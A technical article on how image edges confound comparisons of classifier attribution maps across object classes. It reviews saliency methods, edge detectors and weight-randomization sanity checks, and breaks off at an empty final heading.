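# Controlling for image edges when comparing attribution maps across object classes

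## Attribution maps, edges and the problem of comparing classes

An attribution map, often called a saliency map, is an array of scores for how important each pixel or patch of an image is to one output of a model. For an image classifier, the output is usually the score of one class, such as "dog", and software displays the map as a heat map over the photograph, brightest where the pixels mattered most. People use these maps to check whether a classifier depends on an object or on its surroundings, and to look for faults. They can also average some property of each class's maps over many photographs and compare the averages to see whether the model handles the classes differently.

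Edges, where brightness or colour changes sharply, make it hard to interpret differences between classes' attribution maps. Many attribution maps are bright along edges, some even when the model has learned nothing, and photographs of different objects may contain different amounts of edge. A difference between the average maps of two classes can therefore come from the photographs rather than the model. Controlling for edges means estimating how much of the difference they account for and deciding whether to treat that part as an error or a result.

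### Six ways to make an attribution map

In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is one of its values (one pixel in one colour channel), and $S_c(x)$ is the model's score for class $c$ before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The six methods date from 2013 to 2017, when convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, were the standard image classifiers.

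The simplest method uses the gradient of the class score $S_c$. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) scored each pixel $x_i$ by $|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$ and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the colour channels. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. They warned that such a map might pick out only the most discriminative part of an object, so a small bright patch does not by itself show that the model ignores everything else.

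Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, $x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues describe this product in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The image itself is therefore a factor in the map, and a pixel whose value is zero scores zero whatever its gradient.

A gradient at one point can mislead, because a unit that is switched off has a gradient of zero and may still carry information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, typically black, to the actual image:

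$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For a differentiable model, these values add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives this property alongside the formula. The property affects any comparison of classes. If a model gives birds higher scores than market stalls, the totals of their maps will differ regardless of where in the picture the attribution lies. Researchers who care about location usually divide each map by its total, often after taking absolute values, and the resulting values no longer add up to the score difference.

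Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass at each rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. It passes a signal back only where the unit was active and the incoming signal is positive. In symbols, $R^l = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\,\mathbf{1}[f^l>0]\,R^{l+1}$, where $f^l$ is the unit's activation and $R$ is the backward signal. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) that this gave cleaner pictures than the earlier "deconvnet" method. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) shows that, on a ResNet-34 network, guided backpropagation gives high scores to fewer pixels than plain gradients do. How concentrated a map looks therefore depends partly on the method used to make it.

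Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In the notation of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), that layer holds feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid of activations. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score $S_c$ with respect to its cells, $\alpha_c^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, where $Z$ is the number of cells. It adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_c^k A^k)$. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

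Occlusion measures the importance of an image region without gradients, by how much the probability of the correct class falls when the region is covered. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the image and recorded this probability at each position. In one of their photographs, of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made "tennis ball" the most probable label. The probability can fall because evidence for the class has been covered or because another object in the picture now dominates the prediction, and a crowded scene contains more objects that could do so.

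### Edges and object boundaries

An edge map marks sharp changes of brightness or colour, and a program computes it from the image alone, with no model involved. The Sobel filter is a common way to do so. It lays two 3 by 3 grids of weights, or kernels, over the neighbourhood of each pixel, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, and adds up the products:

$$K_x=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&+1\\-2&0&+2\\-1&0&+1\end{bmatrix}\qquad K_y=\begin{bmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\+1&+2&+1\end{bmatrix}$$

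The left kernel gives $G_x$, the change from left to right, and the right kernel gives $G_y$, the change from top to bottom. Edge strength is the gradient magnitude, $G=\sqrt{G_x^2+G_y^2}$. This gradient is the change in brightness across the image, whereas the gradient in an attribution map is the slope of the model's score as a pixel changes.

Suppose a patch has three rows that each read 50, 50, 200, on a scale where 0 is black and 255 is white. Then $G_x = (200-50)\times(1+2+1) = 600$, $G_y = 0$ and $G = 600$. On a patch of even grey, $G$ is zero. Chang, Kwon and Park (2022) point out in *Edge-oriented Implicit Neural Representation with Channel Tuning* that a steady ramp with slope $a$ comes out as $8a$, so the output is not in brightness units per pixel. That factor cancels when the same filter runs on both classes. In *Sobel Derivatives*, a tutorial for the OpenCV image library, Huamán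 gives $|G_x|+|G_y|$ as an alternative to the full formula. The two agree on vertical and horizontal edges, but the alternative returns about 1.4 times as much on a diagonal edge, so it gives higher values to pictures with many slanting lines. Turning $G$ into a yes-or-no map also requires a scale and a threshold, and both affect how many edges a picture appears to have.

None of this arithmetic identifies objects. *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries Using Local Brightness, Color, and Texture* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2004) defines a boundary as "a change in pixel ownership from one object or surface to another", and an edge as an abrupt change in a low-level feature such as brightness. The outline of a bird is an object boundary, while the bars on its feathers and the gaps between leaves in the tree behind it are texture edges. The widely used Canny detector, which reduces brightness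 gradients to thin lines, marks many edges inside high-contrast textures where no boundary exists, and it misses the boundary between two textures of similar average brightness.

*Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries Using Brightness and Texture*, an earlier version of that work, measured the shortfall on 100 test photographs against boundaries that people had drawn. Its F-measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked pixels that were right with the share of human boundaries that the detector found. Canny scored 0.57, the paper's own detector, which also compared textures, scored 0.67, and people compared with one another scored 0.75. These figures are two decades old and don't show how well current boundary detectors perform, but Canny is a fixed procedure, so edge maps made with it still have this weakness.

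People detect contours partly by recognising the object. Zitnick and Parikh (2012) found that humans who saw only small patches did no better than the leading algorithms of the time, and that recognising the object notably improved contour detection. An edge map computed from local contrast will therefore always mix object outlines with texture edges, and these two kinds of edge can affect a comparison of classes differently.

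### A gap between birds and market stalls

The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates the problem. A researcher runs a classifier on 200 photographs of birds and 200 of market stalls and makes an attribution map for the correct class of each. She summarises each map by its concentration, the share of total attribution that falls on the top-scoring 5 per cent of pixels. Concentration averages 34.5 per cent for the bird maps and 13.5 per cent for the stall maps. The class gap, which is the difference between the two class averages, is 21 percentage points. She concludes that the model treats the classes differently, recognising birds by a few telling details and stalls by the whole scene.

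A procedure that uses no model gives the same figures. It scores every edge pixel 10 and every other pixel 1. Suppose edges cover 5 per cent of each bird picture, which shows a bird against blurred sky, and 30 per cent of each stall picture, which shows crates, awnings, price cards and shoppers. Every hundred pixels of a bird picture then total 145 points, and the top five pixels account for 50 of them, or 34.5 per cent. Every hundred pixels of a stall picture total 370 points, and the top five again account for 50, or 13.5 per cent. The whole gap comes from edge density, the share of pixels that an edge detector marks.

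Her conclusion could still be right. The calculation shows only that a gap of this size could appear even if the model treated birds and stalls identically, or if no model were involved.

### Three routes from edges to the gap

One route is the attribution method itself, which may respond to edges whatever the model has learned. The best-known evidence for this comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who in 2018 compared attribution maps for an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with the output of an edge detector and found some of them strikingly similar. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, and they barely changed when the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, so the size of this effect depends heavily on how each method computes its scores. If birds and stalls had the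 same edges in the same arrangement, even an edge-sensitive method would brighten both sets of maps equally and leave no gap between them.

The photographs themselves can also create a gap between classes, because pictures of one class may contain more edges than pictures of the other, often in the background. This can happen even when the attribution method is faithful. In another constructed case, a model's score for any class rises by the same amount for every contour that fits the class. A bird picture has six such contours and a stall picture has forty. Occlusion would correctly report a few important regions in the bird picture and many in the stall picture, even though the model applied the same rule to both. Whether two real classes differ in this way depends on the particular set of photographs and has to be measured.

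Alternatively, the model may really use contours more for one class, meaning that changing the contours changes that class's score more. A classifier might depend on the outline of the beak and tail for birds, and on patches of colour for stalls. Weakening the outlines would then lower the bird score more than the stall score, even in pictures with equally many edges. In that case the researcher's conclusion is correct, and the edges in the bird maps are the evidence for it.

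Sundararajan and his co-authors described a similar problem, that it is hard to tell whether a map reflects artefacts of the data, the network or the method. They argued that their axioms, the formal conditions that integrated gradients satisfies, rule out artefacts of the method. That claim is too strong here, because a method can meet the axioms and still produce maps whose visible form comes largely from the image. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of their network, the integrated-gradients maps lost the pattern of positive and negative values but still showed the shape of the bird in the photograph.

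### Confounder or mediator

Whether edges should stay in the comparison depends on the path by which they reach the map. With an edge-seeking method, the path starts from the subject of the photograph, which affects how people frame it: a bird through a long lens, a stall from across the street. The framing affects how many edges the picture has and where they lie, and the method marks them. Nothing that the model learned about birds or stalls is on this path. In the case of the faithful method, the path does run through the model, from subject to framing to edges to score to map, but through a rule that is the same for both classes. Along either path, edges are a confounder: a variable that differs between the classes and also changes the attribution summary, without being the effect under study. (Textbooks on causal inference usually reserve the word for a common cause of both things under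 comparison. The looser sense fits here because the effect under study is the model's treatment of the classes, and not every consequence of photographing a bird.)

When the model really uses contours, the causal path starts with the training photographs and their labels. Training sets weights that make the bird score depend more on contours than the stall score does, and the map reflects that dependence. Contours are then a mediator, a variable through which the effect under study operates.

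Whether edges confound the comparison depends on the claim. If the researcher says only that bird maps are more concentrated than stall maps in her 400 photographs, edges are not a confounder, because the statement is true whatever produced the difference. If she says that the model treats birds differently, edges become a confounder, because the blurred skies and crowded awnings could explain the difference instead.

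A single edge count cannot separate the roles, since the edge density of a bird picture includes both the beak and the twigs behind it. Sorting edges into boundaries and textures only partly helps. A model may use the bars on a feather, which are texture, to tell one species from another, while the outline of a passing shopper, which is an object boundary, may not affect the score for "market stall". If the researcher adjusts her gap for total edge density, she removes the effect of the twigs and the shoppers, but also some of the model's dependence on beaks, which she set out to find.

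## How edges enter an attribution map

Some attribution methods mark edges regardless of what the network has learned, because of how they calculate the map. The calculation differs between methods, so when comparing classes, it is useful to know whether a given method would produce more bright pixels for a photograph with more edges, whatever network it is applied to.

### The gradient of a one-layer network

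Adebayo and colleagues worked out a very small case by hand. Their network lays one 3 by 3 filter over every position of a grey image, passes each result through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), and adds up all the outputs to get the score. If the filter has weights $w_{uv}$, with $u$ and $v$ running from $-1$ to $1$, the unit at position $(i,j)$ receives

$$z_{ij}=\sum_{u,v} w_{uv}\,x_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

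and the score is $S=\sum_{i,j}\max(z_{ij},0)$. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Call that slope $a_{ij}$. Away from the borders each pixel feeds nine units, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{u,v} a_{i-u,\,j-v}\,w_{uv}$$

(The paper has plus signs in the subscripts because it uses the mathematician's convolution, which flips the filter first. Neural-network software normally leaves it unflipped.)

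The pixel values no longer appear in the formula, so the image affects the gradient only through the $a$ terms, which show which units around the pixel are on or off. Where the image is flat, all nine units compute the same sum, so they are all on or all off, and every pixel in the region gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some units switch on or off, which changes the gradient.

In a constructed one-dimensional example, the signal falls from 1 to 0 halfway along. Applying the filter $(-1,0,1)$ and adding a bias of 0.1 to each sum gives $z_i=x_{i+1}-x_{i-1}+0.1$. We assume the signal continues at the same level beyond each end, so the borders don't affect the result.

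| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum $z$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unit on ($a$) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient at position $i$ is $a_{i-1}-a_{i+1}$. It is nonzero only where exactly one neighbouring unit is on, which happens at positions 3 to 6. Taking absolute values gives an attribution map with a bright band four pixels wide across the step.

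If the signal rises from 0 to 1 instead, the sums at the step are 1.1, every unit stays on, and the gradient is zero everywhere. A single filter therefore marks edges of only one polarity. The mirror-image filter $(1,0,-1)$, with the same bias, switches off at the rising step and gives a gradient of $-1,-1,1,1$ there. Convolutional networks have many filters in their first layer, and a network with both of these filters marks both kinds of step.

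Once the height of a step exceeds the bias, increasing it further does not change the result. A drop of 0.2 gives the same four values as a drop of 1, while a drop of 0.05 gives nothing. The map therefore resembles the output of a thresholded edge detector, which marks all edges above the threshold equally. The band also has the same strength wherever it occurs, so a row of pixels with six well-separated falling steps receives six times as much attribution as a row with one. The calculation does not involve a class or training.

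It is less clear whether a deep network behaves the same way. Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to stacked convolutional layers, and they have good reason to be cautious. The gradient of a deep ReLU network still depends on the image only through which units are on, but now this includes the units of every layer. Units in later layers take in large parts of the picture, so a pixel in the middle of a clear sky can feed units that also take input from the bird, and the pattern of on and off units above a flat region need not be constant. A classifier also gives some features and positions positive weights and others negative ones, which can disrupt the cancellation that left the flat parts of the example at zero.

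### Multiplying by the image

Image structure enters gradient times input and integrated gradients more directly, because the image is one of the factors multiplied to produce the map. Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping an image fixed and replacing the gradient with random numbers. The input's structure dominated the product, especially for sparse images such as MNIST handwritten digits, where the background is zero.

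A short calculation shows why. Suppose the gradient $g_i$ at each pixel is random and has the same distribution everywhere. The average absolute score is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_i g_i| = |x_i|\;\mathbb{E}\,|g_i|$$

which is the picture itself, multiplied by a constant. In a constructed case, a white feather with value 0.9 scores nine times as much on average as a dark branch with value 0.1, although the gradient carries no information about either. Any one map is grainier than this average, but people recognise shapes easily through grain. Adebayo and colleagues describe the same contrast for a linear model with random weights, where the plain gradient is white noise and integrated gradients returns a noisy copy of the input.

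This multiplication copies brightness into the map, measured from whatever value counts as zero. Edges become visible where regions of different brightness meet. With a baseline image $x'$, the factor becomes $|x_i-x'_i|$, so a black baseline favours bright pixels and a white one favours dark pixels. Many image classifiers take inputs with an average colour already subtracted, so an all-zero baseline corresponds to a mid-grey. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, $x-x'$ is large only near sharp changes, so the factor is an edge map.

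Controlling only for edge density therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison between birds and market stalls. Under a black baseline, a bright sky behind a bird can collect a lot of attribution and spread the map out, even though the sky contains no edges.

In a linear model, weight times input is exactly the amount that a pixel contributes to the score, and a method whose values must add up to the score difference needs to multiply by the input. The picture therefore belongs in the map as part of this calculation, but its presence is not evidence that the network learned the shape. The problem also extends beyond the two methods that multiply explicitly. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of DeepLIFT and one of layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass contributions backwards through the layers, equal gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms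 when the baseline is zero.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Guided backpropagation does not multiply the gradient by the input, yet its maps often look like line drawings of the photograph. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argues that the method partly reconstructs the image, and that the reconstruction has little to do with the network's decision.

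Their argument begins with a random network that has one convolutional layer. The layer applies $N$ filters $w_i$ to small patches $y_j$ of the image, and the score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs, with a weight $V_{ijk}$ for each filter and patch. Going backwards, the signal that arrives at patch $j$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_{ijk})\;w_i\;\mathbf{1}[\,w_i\cdot y_j>0\,]$$

For the plain gradient, $h(V)$ is just $V$. Guided backpropagation discards negative backward signals, so $h(V)=\max(V,0)$.

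Suppose all the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and $N$ is large, so that the sum is close to $N$ times an average. The indicator keeps only the filters that point to the same side as the patch. Their components perpendicular to $y_j$ are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel, leaving an average filter that points along $y_j$. Under guided backpropagation, the factor $h(V)$ has a positive average, so each patch receives a rescaled copy of itself. The overlapping copies add up to an approximation of the photograph for any class $k$. With the plain gradient, $V$ averages zero, so the copies carry random signs, and Nie and colleagues show that the map approaches random noise.

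This result also limits what we can conclude from the one-layer derivation. Sum-pooling gives every output a weight of one, so the units' contributions never cancel through opposite signs. With random output weights at each position, even a flat region gets an uneven gradient and the clean bands disappear. The plain gradient of an untrained convolutional network therefore does not necessarily show edges.

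Image recovery needs small patches as well as many filters. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand such filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but noise from a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each linked to every pixel. On a picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still did not recover the image as well as a convolutional network with 64 filters. The older deconvnet method produced noise in the small convolutional network too, but began to recover the image once the researchers added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

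The argument is less rigorous for trained networks than for random ones, because trained weights are not independent draws from a normal distribution. Nie and colleagues make two approximations. First, trained filters occupy a small part of the space of possible patches, and many first-layer filters detect edges, so patches without edges tend to activate no filters and drop out of the reconstruction. The result is closer to an edge drawing than to the complete photograph recovered from a random network. Second, in VGG-16, a convolutional classifier from 2014, the backward signals from different units of the first fully connected layer appear nearly identical. Combining them with positive weights then gives roughly the same filtered version of the image for every class. The paper supports this second approximation with weight histograms for two randomly chosen units, which is weak evidence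 for a layer with thousands of units, although maps for different classes did look almost the same.

If the approximation holds, a difference between two classes' guided-backpropagation maps mostly reflects a difference between their filtered photographs. The filter is learned, so the maps depend somewhat on training. But the network applies the same filter to birds and to stalls, so the difference gives little information about whether it classifies them differently. Guided Grad-CAM has the same problem because it multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, which supplies the fine detail.

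### Coarse grids, patches, superpixels and attention

Other families of methods do not trace fine edges in this way, but they have their own spatial patterns. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen methods on eight image classifiers and 1,000 photographs. The classifiers included vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let each patch draw on information from the others, a step called attention. The study's results bear on the resolution and spread of the maps, but it did not measure overlap with edges, so the edge bias has to be inferred from how each map is made.

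Grad-CAM has weak edge bias at the scale of pixels. On three of the transformers, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, it computes a 7 by 7 grid, which the software enlarges 32 times to cover a picture 224 pixels wide. A cell 32 pixels across can't follow the outline of a beak. On Swin-B, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box around the object in every photograph, but only 51 per cent of the attribution lay within the object's exact outline, compared with 18 per cent for a random map. The maps also showed square blocks whose borders come from the grid rather than the picture. Edge bias could still enter at a larger scale if a cell full of crates and price cards produces stronger activations than a cell of empty sky, because coarse cells would blur that difference without removing it.

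Occlusion does not use gradients or multiply by the image, so it has no built-in tendency to trace contours. The size of the covering square and the distance it moves each time limit the map's detail. A grey square placed on a blue sky removes almost nothing but adds four sharp edges of its own, whereas the same square placed on a stall also removes dozens of edges. A fall in the score can reflect either the evidence removed or the network's response to a strange new shape, and the balance between the two changes with the background. RISE, a related method, covers the picture with many random masks and averages them, weighted by the score each one leaves. It draws the masks independently of the picture, so the masks themselves cannot follow contours. Its maps were the most diffuse in the benchmark, with a sparseness of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where higher values mean more concentrated attribution.

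LIME maps contain image edges because of how they are built. LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, then hides different combinations of them and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Each superpixel gets a single value. Since the segmentation algorithm places borders where the colour changes, the borders between values would follow visible contours even if the values were random. The edge pixels themselves need not score highly, so a test that correlates the map with an edge map could show little correlation, while one that compares the outlines within the map to the edges in the picture would show close agreement. Some segmentation algorithms also cut a crowded picture into more and smaller pieces than a plain one, so the concentration of a LIME map made with them depends partly on how crowded the picture is.

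LIME had the highest sparseness in the benchmark, 0.76 to 0.90. Nishankar and colleagues warn that sparseness does not separate how selective a map is from how coarse it is, because a method that scores large blocks can appear more concentrated than one that scores every pixel.

Attention maps start from the network's own routing of information. Attention rollout, the best-known way to combine them, takes the attention matrix $A_L$ of each layer $L$, which holds the weight that each patch gives to every other, and multiplies through the network:

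$$R_L=\tfrac12\,(A_L+I)\,R_{L-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for information that skips the attention step, and the recursion begins with $R_0=I$. The final map is the row of the last matrix that belongs to the classification token, an extra element that collects information for the decision. On ViT-B/16 each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so the map again cannot trace a fine contour. The formula also contains no class score, so a photograph's map is the same whether the researcher asks about "bird" or "market stall". Nishankar and colleagues found the maps nearly flat. The brightest point fell inside the object's box 64 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for a random point. If the method is biased, it would be towards patches that attract attention for any reason, and the benchmark does not show whether those patches have more edges.

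Gradient maps for transformers have full resolution, but the architecture can leave a pattern in them. In maps for Swin, which computes attention inside small windows, Nishankar and colleagues saw a fine texture aligned with the windows, though they did not measure it. Such a texture would appear in maps for every class, but it could make a map look more detailed when its photograph has little detail.

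### High frequencies and the cost of smoothing

Plain gradient maps of trained networks are grainy, with scores that jump between neighbouring pixels. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trace much of this grain to the ReLU. They describe a map by its spatial frequencies, the slow and fast waves that add up to it. Broad blobs consist mostly of low frequencies, while sharp lines and pixel-sized speckle need high ones. Their summary statistic is the expected frequency,

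$$\mathrm{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$.

A ReLU has a corner at zero, so describing it takes many high frequencies, whereas a smooth function needs few. Taking the gradient multiplies each frequency component by $\omega$, which strengthens the high frequencies further. These frequencies describe how the network's output changes with pixel values, while those of the map describe how it changes across the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with a theorem for data in which neighbouring values are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. Under its assumptions, a network with more high-frequency content also has more of it in its gradient maps.

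To test this, they trained networks that differed only in their activation function. They replaced the ReLU with softplus, $\frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, which rounds off the corner and approaches a ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Across three datasets and ten random starts for each setting, expected frequency rose with $\beta$. For a small convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with $\beta=0.9$, in the paper's units. This is good evidence that the activation function affects the grain. But the networks were modest, and they stopped training on Imagenette at 60 per cent accuracy so that all versions would be comparable. With longer training, networks with smoother activations were somewhat less accurate. The prediction also failed for a vision transformer, where expected frequency was slightly lower with ReLU than with the smoother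 GELU function.

A power spectrum measures how much fine detail a map contains but not where it is. A drawing of a bird's outline and a field of speckle can therefore have similar spectra, so high-frequency content alone does not show that a map contains edges. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that certain peaks in their spectra come from the network's use of object edges, and they note that the mid-range peak fades on smaller images. They did not alter the edges to see whether the peaks moved, so the link to edges remains a conjecture.

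Smoothing removes much of the grain. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that this also makes integrated gradients and guided backpropagation look more coherent. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the averaged map is clearer but slightly less precise about the image at hand. The loss has an exact description. The average of the gradients at noisy inputs is the gradient of a different function, the network's score averaged over the same noise:

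$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\varepsilon)]$$

SmoothGrad is therefore a faithful map of a blurred stand-in for the network.

The constructed one-layer example shows how smoothing can affect edges. We add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every position of the signal and average the gradients over many noisy copies. The units in the flat parts are then on 56 per cent of the time, and those at the falling step 10 per cent of the time. The gradient at the falling step shrinks from 1 to 0.45, still with opposite signs on the two sides. At the rising step, where the gradient was zero without noise, the units are on 94 per cent of the time and the smoothed gradient has a size of 0.38. The smoothed map therefore marks an edge to which the network had no sensitivity at the original input. Smoothing made this map more like the output of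 an ordinary edge detector, so it is no substitute for an edge control.

Mehrpanah and colleagues call the distance between the two functions' gradients the explanation gap, and estimate it from how much a method changes the expected frequency. They report results for the small Imagenette network with ReLU and for two networks trained on the full ImageNet.

| Method | Small ReLU network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
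|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

A large value is a warning that the method has changed the fine detail a lot. A small value is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because two maps can have the same expected frequency and highlight different pixels. Integrated gradients scores well here even though it multiplies by the input image. Guided backpropagation probably scores zero on ViT-B/16 because it changes only how signals pass back through ReLUs, and this network uses GELU, so standard software would return the ordinary gradient.

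Some of the graininess in an attribution map comes from the network's random starting weights. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 network on Imagenette, each from different starting weights. The copies were about equally accurate, but the variation between their gradient maps was 70 per cent larger than the average map. SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME maps also varied. Averaging over tens of networks removed most of the variation, but it would not remove any edge bias that all the networks share.

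The ratio of average map to variation also differed between object classes, and those differences did not track how well the networks predicted. If a class's maps vary more between training runs, its map from any single network can look less concentrated, even if its images have the same edge density as those of other classes. With only one trained network, a researcher cannot tell whether a difference between classes comes from this variation, from edges, or from what the network has learned.

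## Experiments on whether attribution maps follow edges or evidence

Randomization tests check whether destroying a network's learned weights changes its attribution map for the same photograph. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should change. A study from February 2026 instead added a watermark to photographs and varied whether it helped the network in training.

### Randomizing weights and labels

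Adebayo and colleagues made an attribution map with a trained network, replaced some of the network's weights with random numbers, and made the map again. In the cascading version of their 2018 test, they worked from the output layer toward the input, randomizing one more block of layers at each step until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3 on ImageNet. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes.

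The researchers compared maps using Spearman rank correlation, which measures whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance. They calculated it with both signed scores and absolute values. For the ImageNet maps, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window, and compared histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the lines in each part of a map. Gradient maps compared with noise scored close to zero on all these measures, so a high value is unlikely to be chance.

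Unlike plain gradients and Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were insensitive to weight randomization at every step and in every network. The researchers also tested guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, and its maps with trained and completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

Integrated gradients kept the bird's shape but lost the pattern of signs. For both this method and gradient times input, the rank correlation stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. For example, suppose that in a row of four pixels the trained network's map has the values 0.9, −0.8, 0.2, −0.1 and the random network's map has 0.9, 0.8, −0.2, −0.1. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank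 correlation of the signed values is only 0.2.

Researchers usually calculate concentration from absolute values. If they compared birds with market stalls this way, they would keep the part of the map that survived randomization and discard the signs, which depended on the weights.

Later work supports the explanation that the surviving shape comes from multiplying by the image. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that gradient times input still showed the structure of a bird no matter which layer of a VGG-19 network was randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) calculated integrated gradients and several related methods without multiplying by the image, and all were sensitive to the weights.

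In their label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST instead of replacing the network's weights. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, which left them no better than chance on new pictures. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and integrated gradients kept the digit's shape. The test used only small pictures, mostly with a plain background, so it provides little evidence about edges in photographs.

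They also multiplied a photograph by its own edge map, which blacked out everything except the edges, and ran the attribution methods on the result. This tests the role of edges more directly than putting an edge detector's output next to the maps. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave maps similar to those for the full photograph. The paper concludes that saliency methods "mostly use the edges of the image", but they judged the similarity by eye and reported it only for these two methods.

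### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that some tasks cannot distinguish a good method from a bad one. On MNIST, a map from a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map from a random network may do so too, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can then agree even if the method depends fully on the model.

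They addressed this by designing tasks in which part of the picture is irrelevant. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. In another, they pasted together two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name the object from a fixed group that included espresso, which it did with a test accuracy of about 77 per cent. In the examples they show, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network, while a random network's maps highlighted both halves of the picture.

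Yona and Greenfeld present this as confounding. In their causal graph the task affects both the trained model and the choice of images, so the effect of training on a map $S$ for image $x$ needs to be averaged over tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random one. "Confounding" is a debatable name for this, because the test already holds the image fixed, which blocks the path from task to image to map. The remaining effect is that training changes the maps more for some tasks than for others. They are still right that the lack of change on MNIST or ImageNet does not show that a method ignores the model on every task.

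Their results rule out the strongest reading of the 2018 findings, that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but do not show that its maps are free of edge bias. Training can move a map from the baboon to the espresso while the map still consists mainly of the cup's outline. The evidence is also limited to example pictures, with no measurement over many images.

### What survives when the top layers are random

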